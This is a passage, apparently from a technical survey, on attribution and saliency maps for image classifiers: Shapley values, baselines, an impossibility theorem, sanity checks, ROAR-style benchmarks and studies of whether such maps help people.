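Here x′ is the replacement, for instance a blurred copy of the photograph. The first term is the score of the altered image, and the second is a penalty for every pixel removed. The result is roughly the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score. An unrestricted search might find scattered pixels that act like an adversarial example, so the method also favours smooth masks. The researcher has to choose λ, which sets the balance between the two terms. In a later method called extremal perturbations, Fong and her colleagues instead fix the area of the mask, for example at 10% of the image, and search for the region of that size with the greatest effect.

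### Shapley values and a function with two sufficient inputs

Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the winnings of a team fairly among its members, and attribution researchers apply it with pixels as the members. Start from the baseline and switch the pixels to their values in the image one by one, in some order. Each pixel gets the change in the score at the moment it is switched. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

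φᵢ = average over orders of [ f(pixels before i, and i) − f(pixels before i) ]

The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, so practical methods such as SHAP approximate the average over these orders or treat each group of pixels as a single unit.

Suppose a network's score is the larger of two inputs, one for horns and one for a tail:

f = max(a, b)

Both inputs are 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Removing either alone leaves the score at 1, as with the duplicate units in the ablation experiments, so occlusion gives both inputs zero. When the inputs are added to the baseline one at a time, the first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is one half.

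| Method | a | b | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one input | 0 | 0 | How much does the score fall if only this input is missing? |
| Add one input to the baseline | 1 | 1 | How much does the score rise if only this input is present? |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | How much does this input add on average, over all orders? |
| RISE, with each input visible half the time | 1 | 1 | What is the average score while this input is visible? |

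RISE would give a score of 0.75 to an input that has no effect on this function, because at least one of a and b is visible in three quarters of the masks. Fong and Vedaldi's method picks the mask with the lowest total. The total is 1 for removing nothing, 1 + λ for removing one input, and 2λ for removing both, so the best mask removes both if λ is below one half. A search for the smallest set of inputs that preserves the score would instead keep either a or b, and the choice would be arbitrary.

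Integrated Gradients has a problem here because the gradient of max(a, b) is undefined wherever a = b, which is everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If b is 0.99 instead, a is larger all along the line and gets the entire score of 1, while b gets nothing. The Shapley values are still almost equal, at 0.505 and 0.495. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example with the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley values are one half each. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

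These numbers are all valid, but they need not agree, because the methods measure how the score would respond to different counterfactual changes to the image. Covering the grass tests whether the network still recognises the cow without it, while covering the cow tests whether the grass alone is enough for the network to predict "cow". A Shapley value combines the results of these two tests with those for every partial combination of image regions.

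### The baseline

Most of these methods compare the image with another input, called the baseline, so their results depend on which baseline is used. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, Integrated Gradients gives 2 with a baseline of −1, 1 with a baseline of 0, and 0 with a baseline of 1. All three answers are correct, because each is the change in f from that baseline to x = 2.

Integrated Gradients can produce strange maps for photographs because its formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any pixel that already has its baseline value gets exactly zero. With a black baseline, the black patches of a black-and-white cow get no credit, however much the network relies on them. With a white baseline, the same happens to the white patches.

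Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content, such as a black image or random noise. They explain that a low score isn't enough, because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scored zero for "elephant", and a map made with that baseline would partly reflect the microscope. Black images and noise both meet these requirements but can give different maps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't affect the attributions if the network and baseline are adjusted to match. The attributions still depend on the choice of baseline.

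Blurring a region removes detail, but a blurred pasture is still green. Covering it with a grey square removes the colour but adds four sharp edges, and the network may react to these instead of to the missing grass. Transformers can process a variable number of patches, so TIS, one of the methods that Schinagl and colleagues survey, leaves patches out instead of replacing them. This avoids having to choose a replacement, but a network trained only on complete images may still behave unusually when patches are missing.

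Every photograph has something at each position, so removing part of it means putting something else there, and no replacement is neutral. The replacement should therefore fit the question. For example, someone who wants to know whether a network would recognize a cow on a beach should replace the grass around the cow with sand.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that any method satisfying both completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves.

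Suppose an engineer wants to know whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the "cow" score. Two functions of a single input show why a complete method may not help:

f₁(x) = x/2

f₂(x) = x up to 1.5, and 3 − x beyond that

f₁ and f₂ are both 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in the score, so every complete method gives 1 for both functions. But at x = 2, increasing the input raises f₁ and lowers f₂, so we can't determine from the attribution whether it would raise or lower the score. The same problem arises for each pixel of an image if the score is a sum of functions of single pixels, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear and both give each pixel the change in its own function.

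Bilodeau and colleagues formalise this as a test that uses the attributions to decide between two descriptions of the network's behaviour near the image. They score the test by adding the rate at which it accepts the first description when it is true to the rate at which it rejects that description when it is false. A coin flip scores 1, and no test that uses only the attributions can guarantee a higher score.

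The theorem's two main assumptions are, roughly, that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about, and that the network belongs to a class of functions rich enough to behave one way near the image and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption. The first matters too. If the baseline in the example were 1.9 instead of 0, the attributions would be 0.05 for f₁ and −0.1 for f₂, and their signs would give the right answer.

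The result concerns what the attributions can guarantee, not what they reveal about a typical trained network. An ordinary network may not contain the awkward functions in the proof, but an engineer can't tell this from the map. The theorem also leaves several things possible:

- For a weighted sum of pixels, complete and linear methods can recover the sign of each weight from any baseline that differs from the image at that pixel.
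- The gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It distinguishes f₁ from f₂ immediately, though only for very small changes.
- An engineer can ask the network directly. To find out whether a brighter pixel raises the score, she can brighten it by several amounts and record the results.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the network repeatedly, which they argue can work better than many complicated attribution methods once someone has defined the task precisely. Their argument is persuasive for a question about one pixel or one patch of grass. Repeated evaluation is harder when the question concerns many regions that may interact, because the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

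Partly in response to the theorem, *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method whose scores don't have to add up to the prediction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. That alone doesn't show that the scores are informative.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. In the example of the two sufficient inputs, a group containing both would get a score of 1, so the credit would not have to be divided between them. Choosing the groups remains difficult. *Sum-of-Parts* also summarises the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as saying that linear models cannot capture complex ones. This is misleading because the example of f₁ and f₂ involves no approximation, and the attribution is exactly what completeness requires.

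Another objection is that a map can highlight parts of the image that are statistically unrelated to the label. Suppose the brightness of a cow's coat in a photograph depends on both the coat and the weather, and the network subtracts the brightness of the sky to correct for the weather. The score then depends on the sky, even though the sky has no statistical connection with the label "cow". *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressors and lists the gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values among the methods that give them importance. Highlighting the sky is correct if the map is supposed to show what the network uses, since changing the sky would change the score, but wrong if the map is supposed to show which parts of a photograph are associated with cows.

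### Networks that learn to produce maps

Instead of deriving a map from axioms, researchers can train a second network to produce maps that score well on a chosen measure. Schinagl and colleagues do this for a fixed classifier, using two common measures of quality. Deletion replaces the pixels with a blank reference image, starting with those that the map ranks highest, and averages the class score along the way:

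deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f( image with the top k pixels removed )

A good map should make the score fall quickly, so a lower average is better. Insertion adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a higher average is better.

Both measures depend only on the order of the pixels, which changes suddenly when two pixels swap places. Gradient descent needs small changes in the map to produce small changes in the result, so Schinagl and colleagues use a soft order, in which a pixel can be partly in the top k. They can then calculate how to adjust the second network so that its maps score better. Once trained, this network produces a map for a new photograph in a single pass, and the user can refine the map with a few further steps on that photograph.

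This is particularly useful for transformers. Many methods alter a transformer's input in whole patches, so their maps look blocky, while the trained network gives each pixel its own value. Schinagl and colleagues report maps that closely follow the outlines of objects and better scores on their measures. Sharp outlines are not evidence that a map is faithful, though, and we should expect good scores from a network trained to achieve them.

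The maps also have the same problems as the measures. The blank reference is another baseline, so replacing black with blur changes what the second network is trained to find. The second network could even learn to exploit the classifier's reactions to unnatural images instead of finding the evidence the classifier uses in real ones. Schinagl and colleagues guard against this by removing regions instead of single pixels during training and by varying the grid that defines the regions. Their maps only rank the pixels, so they are not complete and the impossibility theorem does not apply to them. But the rankings can be wrong for a photograph unlike those the second network was trained on, and to check them, the engineer still has to change the image and measure the score.

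## Tests of attribution maps against known answers

There is usually no correct attribution map to test a method against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that if researchers already knew which pixels mattered to a network, they wouldn't need to estimate each pixel's importance. But researchers can construct cases where they know part of the answer. For example, if they scramble a network's weights, a map that depends on what the network learned should change. If they delete the pixels that an accurate map ranks highest, the network should do worse.

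### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights in the top layer of a trained network with random numbers and recomputed its attribution maps. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until every layer was random. In a separate test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Their similarity measures included SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images are, and rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

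Maps made with the gradient and with Grad-CAM changed a lot when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use a network. A map that stays the same when the weights are random can't help an engineer find a fault in them, even if it shows the outline of a bird and so looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird".

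The results for Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird was still visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation dropped to zero almost immediately if they kept the signs of the attributions. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the black background of an MNIST digit gets zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape remains visible even when the attributions inside it are meaningless. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and also found a rank correlation near zero for Integrated Gradients once the last layer was random.

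Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. Most of them had helped to introduce LRP, which scores poorly on it. In another test, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. LRP and guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

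Part of their explanation is that the scrambling test favours noise. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and printed new noise each time would therefore pass easily. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for some of their success.

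Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely, because scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the untouched lower layers and g for the scrambled upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on the lake, whatever g is. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as every unit in another group of the same size. By a theorem that Binder and colleagues prove, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger total contribution is then at most about 3%. In a ResNet, some connections bypass the scrambled layer altogether. When the researchers scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, and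 the LRP map rightly stayed almost the same.

These arguments are convincing for partly scrambled networks, but they don't justify guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even when every layer was random. It may do well in patch-blurring tests simply because edges tend to lie on the object, which most networks need for their predictions. So a map can highlight a useful region without reflecting anything the network learned.

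Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling has any effect on the maps, not to compare methods that pass. This seems right, since passing shows only that the image alone doesn't determine the map, which is also true of a map of random noise.

Hedström and colleagues have since proposed a cheaper version that measures how complex the maps are instead of how similar. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula as

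score = (c_random − c_trained) / c_trained

where c_trained is the complexity of the map for the trained network and c_random its complexity for a fully scrambled one. As *REPEAT* (2024) explains, a high positive score is good, because it means that the random network's maps are more complex. Values of 5 and 6 would give a score of 0.2. A generator of pure noise would score about zero, so this version no longer favours noise. But a method whose maps changed completely and stayed equally complex would also score zero, although its maps clearly depend on the weights.

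Kindermans and colleagues tested attribution maps by changing a network and its input so that the output stays the same, which means any change in the map is an error. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation metrics, calls this a shift-invariance test. Suppose a network calculates 2x from a pixel x. If someone adds 0.5 to every pixel and adjusts the network to calculate 2(x − 0.5), its output stays the same. But for a pixel that was originally 1, the attribution calculated by multiplying the gradient by the input rises from 2 to 3.

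### Deleting pixels and retraining

Deletion scores have a serious flaw, because a network may react to the strange look of an image with missing pixels rather than to the missing information. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was evidently still there.

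Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network after every deletion:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. A lower accuracy counts in favour of the map.

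The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. One ranking wrongly put the 12 uninformative inputs first, so removing inputs in that order should have had little effect on accuracy at first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

On ImageNet and two other photographic datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, whatever share of the pixels Hooker and colleagues removed. They were also no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't beat the random ranking either. But squaring the 15 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance (VarGrad), gave results far better than random. The researchers could not explain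 why such a small change mattered so much.

A weakness of ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. Suppose a network recognises cows only by the grass, and its maps correctly highlight the grass. Once the grass is removed, a new network can learn to recognise cows by their shape, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct maps score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide a good ranking. They expect accuracy to drop suddenly once all of that information has been removed, as it did in their artificial data. But in this example a correct map ranks the cow's shape low, so the drop would come very late.

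The shape of the deleted area also matters. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random deletion on a dataset of bird photographs. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks.

| Deleted area | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

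Neither deleting scattered pixels nor deleting a random rectangle uses any information about a network, yet the rectangle scores much better as an explanation under ROAR. An attribution method that beats scattered pixels could therefore still score worse than a random rectangle.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several methods before running the test. Blurring only processes the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the ROAR result, in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also give an example with two pixels where the label depends only on the first. A map that correctly marks the pixel a network uses will sometimes mark the second. Always deleting the first pixel, without reference to the network, gets a better score.

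This casts doubt on the success of the squared and variance-based maps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these maps tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Across the unblurred maps in Song and colleagues' study, the smoothness of the deleted areas accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share deleted. This is only a correlation, but the blurring experiment suggests that smoothness is at least partly the cause. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing a new method's maps made it perform as well as Grad-CAM.

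In 2022, Rong and colleagues found a different flaw in ROAR. The outline of the deleted area can reveal the class, since a grey patch shaped like a cow is still recognisable. Their variant, ROAD, reduces this leak but still gives smoother maps better scores. Blurring the maps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of deletion with three runs each, which required 120 training runs. The paper used CIFAR-10 because this would have taken too much computation on ImageNet.

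A good ROAR result therefore shows that the deleted pixels contained information about the label that was hard to recover from the rest of the image. This is a fact about the dataset, and the original network may or may not have used those pixels.

### Deleting one patch from a prepared network

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, test every attribution method on the same network, which they first train on images with missing patches so that such images aren't unfamiliar to it during the test. They divide every image into 16 patches and train an existing network for 30 more epochs on ImageNet, with one random patch missing from half of the images. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or any attribution map, so it can't reveal the class.

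One test deletes the patches of each image one at a time and records how far the score for the correct class falls. It also adds up the map's attributions within each patch. The result for the image is the rank correlation between the drops in score and the attribution totals. Suppose deleting four patches lowers the score by 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the map gives these patches totals of 3, 4, 1 and 0. The map has the first two in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.8. The method's final score is the average correlation over all test images.

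The extra training did little harm. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 76.9% on complete images, and from 41.9% to 54.0% on images missing the patch whose removal hurt it most. The prepared ResNet-50's output probabilities were also much closer to the original's than a VGG-16's were. The ranking of the methods hardly changed when the researchers filled the gaps with noise or blur, or repeated the training.

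Integrated Gradients with a baseline of random noise scored highest among the methods that work on an ordinary ResNet-50, at 0.255, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.236. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the winning combinations in ROAR, scored only 0.075. Even 0.255 is a weak correlation, so on a typical photograph the best of these maps gives only a rough idea of which patches matter most.

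Two networks designed to be explainable did better. B-cos, a modified ResNet-50, scored 0.314 and was only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. BagNet-33 scored 0.797 but classified only 68.4% of images correctly. The test suits BagNet's design almost perfectly, because BagNet adds up evidence from small areas of the image, so deleting a patch removes little more than that patch's own evidence.

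The same attribution methods generally scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lowest on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On ViT-B/16, Integrated Gradients with the noise baseline and a version of LRP adapted to transformers scored best, while attention rollout ranked in the middle. Deeper and wider ResNets had lower scores than smaller ones. Removing batch normalization raised the scores, as did calculating the attributions before the final step that turns class scores into probabilities.

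Among the networks tested, the more accurate ones tended to have lower attribution scores. In 2023 Akhtar found no study that rigorously established such a trade-off, although many researchers assumed it. Hesse and colleagues present their results as the first large-scale confirmation, but these results cover only about a dozen networks, and B-cos shows that the loss in accuracy can be very small.

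The main objection to the test is that it deletes only one patch at a time. As with occlusion, if either of a cow's horns is enough for the network, both seem unimportant, and a map that credits them scores lower. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a necessary simplification, since an exact account of how all the patches interact would be as complicated as the network. A high score therefore shows that a map predicts the effect of removing one region, which is useful, but not the effect of removing several together. The test also ignores the order of pixels within a patch. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

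### Planted cues and synthetic birds

Researchers know more of the answer if they create the data themselves. For example, they could assign the labels "cow" and "horse" to photographs at random and add a small yellow tag to every photograph labelled "cow". The animals no longer predict the label, so a network that does better than chance on new photographs must be using the tag. A map for "cow" that highlights the animal and not the tag is wrong, however sensible it looks. The images from the experiments on simplicity bias, which joined digits to photographs, could serve the same purpose because the networks ignored the photographs completely.

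Even with planted cues, it can be unclear what a correct map should highlight. In this example, a missing tag is evidence for "horse", so a correct map for a horse might have to highlight places where there is nothing to see. A cue can also be spread over the whole image. If every "cow" photograph were slightly brighter, a viewer could not tell from any highlighted region that brightness was the cue.

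An attribution method can pass a test with planted tags and still be a poor way to discover shortcuts nobody suspects. The researchers running the test know where the tag is and can count the highlighted pixels inside it. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may overlook a few bright pixels beside a cow, or take them for noise.

FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, consists of images of synthetic birds whose parts researchers can remove one by one. Removing a beak leaves a complete picture of a bird without a beak, instead of a photograph with a grey square in it. Researchers compare the effect of removing each part on the network's output with the importance that an explanation gives that part. Unlike a planted tag, the dataset doesn't force the network to use any particular part, so researchers measure which parts it uses. These images are much simpler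 than photographs, so a method that works on them may not work on real images.

### Why the tests rank methods differently

The plain gradient passes the scrambling test but does worse than chance in ROAR. Guided backpropagation fails the scrambling test but beats the gradient when Binder and colleagues blur patches. Hesse and colleagues made a more systematic comparison by running 19 methods through four tests. Ranked by their published scores, with 1 as the best, six of the methods came out as follows:

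| Method | Gradual deletion | One patch, unprepared network | One patch, prepared network | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| RISE | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise baseline | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 18 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 8 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Absolute gradient | 16 | 10 | 8 | 15 |

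The ranks for FunnyBirds deserve less weight than the others, because all 19 scores lie between 0.48 and 0.59.

Most of the disagreement is between gradual deletion and the other tests. Gradual deletion continues until nothing is left of the image, but the map describes the complete image. Hesse and colleagues tested whether this mismatch matters by making a new map after every step. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input then rose from near the bottom to the top of the ranking. The original test had also favoured maps without negative values, but the new version did not. The sign of an attribution seems to matter for small changes to an image, while its size matters more once much of the image is gone.

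The results of the two tests that delete a single patch agree much better, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Preparing the network still changed the top-ranked method from Grad-CAM to Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM and its relatives did best in both tests that use images unfamiliar to the network.

Each test evaluates the maps on a different prediction, so none of these rankings is simply wrong. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a small object disappears from a photograph should give more weight to the single-patch test with a prepared network than to gradual deletion.

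### Current practice

Researchers who propose new methods have not settled on one test. Schinagl and colleagues rely on deletion and insertion, the measures they train for. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the scrambling test to support a new transformer design, and reports that the design's maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) also uses the scrambling test and reports 12 correlations between original and scrambled maps. Eleven lie between −0.18 and 0.30, and the twelfth, for a layer scrambled on its own, is 0.92. The method may be insensitive to that layer, or scrambling the layer may have had little effect on the network's output. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, a problem Binder and colleagues had described.

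*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, which concerns satellite and aerial images, combines the complexity version of the scrambling test with another check. This second check compares the map for the correct class with the map for a different class and counts a low SSIM as good. Maps of random noise would also score well on it. Low similarity isn't always the correct result either, because a network may use the same river as evidence for one class and against another.

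Despite the criticism, ROAR is still widely used, according to the 2026 version of the paper by Song and colleagues. They call the choice of metric contentious and recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the ROAR result. Hesse and colleagues suggest running several tests, which software such as the Quantus toolkit makes easier. But when the results conflict, researchers still have to decide which to believe, and with dozens of metrics to choose from, they may be tempted to report the ones that favour their own method.

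## Studies with people and audits of real systems

A saliency map can do well in tests that delete pixels or scramble weights and still be useless to the person looking at it. Specialists auditing trained systems have used explanations to find some striking faults, but participants in many controlled experiments have learned little or nothing from similar maps.

### Predicting a network's output

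Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output for a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) based an experiment on this idea in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then tried to predict its output for seven new images. Some participants also saw an attribution map for each image they studied, while others saw no map. A control group saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the network. Nobody saw maps while predicting, because a map might give away the network's answer.

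The researchers scored each type of map by its utility:

utility = accuracy of participants who studied maps / accuracy of participants who did not

The study used three tasks. In one, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by outline. In the third, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, a pair it often confuses. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the predictions that participants saw were wrong, so recognising the animals was not enough to do well. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests.

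| Maps studied | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy on the huskies and wolves by about 21 points, which corresponds to a utility of 1.34. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly there. On the leaves, only the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly, and no method helped with the foxes.

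Colin and colleagues found that the maps' deletion scores, a common measure of faithfulness, did not predict which maps would help. Maps with better scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. Since deletion scores have serious flaws, this is better evidence about the measure than about faithfulness. The complexity of the maps did not explain the failure either. The best predictor of whether a map would help was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A map can show that the network used a fox's ears, but not whether it used their length, shape or colour. If the ears are highlighted for both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know which difference between them the network used.

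This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three tasks. Any other difference between the foxes and the huskies and leaves would also have correlated with the failure. The fox task also covers only one pair of classes, chosen because the network confuses them, so the result doesn't show that maps are useless for ImageNet in general.

Fel drew two hypotheses from these results in his thesis. Networks may need to reason more like people before maps of their reasoning can help, or the maps may leave out too much. To test the first hypothesis, he trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as predict labels, and their accuracy rose. The second led him to develop CRAFT, a method for extracting concepts.

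### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A user who relies on a classifier usually wants to know whether to believe its answer. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help users decide. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, mostly on a dataset of 200 bird species that few people can tell apart. They compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be explainable. BagNet adds up evidence from small areas of an image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with stored patches from the training images.

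In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the species' names so that participants had to use the explanations. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in the first task and 25% in the second.

| Method | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the right species, network correct | Picked the right species, network wrong |
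|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps accepted wrong predictions nearly as often as correct ones. When the network was wrong, they did no better than chance at finding the right species.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants which species the network had predicted. With Grad-CAM, participants identified the prediction 69.2% of the time when it was correct and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. The maps therefore gave people some idea of what the network had predicted, but hardly any idea of whether it was correct. This isn't necessarily a fault in the maps, because a faithful map of a confident mistake should show the evidence that led to it, and someone who can't identify the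 bird can't tell that the evidence is bad.

Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their study can't establish that the explanations caused it, because people may tend to believe a computer's answer anyway and there was no comparison group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the names were hidden. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes HIVE's treatment of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, arguing that people are unreliable when rating vague qualities on a fine scale and that HIVE hid the activation values such networks use to weigh their evidence. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. One ProtoPNet explanation contains ten patches, each with its source image, a heatmap, a similarity score and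 a weight.

People liked having explanations even though they used them poorly. Participants wanted a model without explanations to be more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations, by an average of 6.2 percentage points in low-risk settings, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9 points in high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after seeing how they had done in the task.

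### Predicting the activation of a unit

Researchers have also tested explanations of what a network has learned. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthesised images with ordinary photographs as explanations of single channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then judged which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

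In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% of the time with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of photographs. When people saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

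Feature visualizations therefore tell people something about a unit, but looking up the photographs that activate it most is simpler and works better. Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs, although engineers usually want to understand how networks respond to photographs. Borowski and colleagues also made the test easy by taking the two test images from the extremes of the channel's activation range, so the results don't show whether people could predict a moderate activation.

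In these experiments on feature visualization, people who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Channels that researchers had picked as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a similar experiment to compare nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier for people to understand, and the newest networks seemed harder to understand than older ones. An engineer therefore can't assume that a more accurate network will have units that are easier to understand. However, the paper measures only how well people understand individual units. Directions from a sparse autoencoder might be readable even in a network whose units aren't.

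### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies give people very different tasks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated gradient maps from three versions of a network. For each map, they rated whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings measure people's satisfaction with the maps rather than how much the maps help them.

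Other studies give people tasks with right or wrong answers. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) recruited 200 people from 21 countries and showed them maps for photographs containing at least two objects. Participants had to judge which object each map indicated without seeing the text prompt behind it. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 participants to match a highlighted concept in an image with one of five candidate explanations. Tasks like these test whether people can read an explanation, but not whether it matches what the network computes or whether people can do anything useful with it.

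*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a study closer to real use. Three radiologists reviewed 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they had already seen every scan by the time the maps appeared. Colin and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for this design and tested each condition on different people. The maps also showed the radiologists where the network had found something suspicious. They may have benefited from this second opinion itself, in which case a plain marker on the scan could have worked as well.

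### Horses and a source tag

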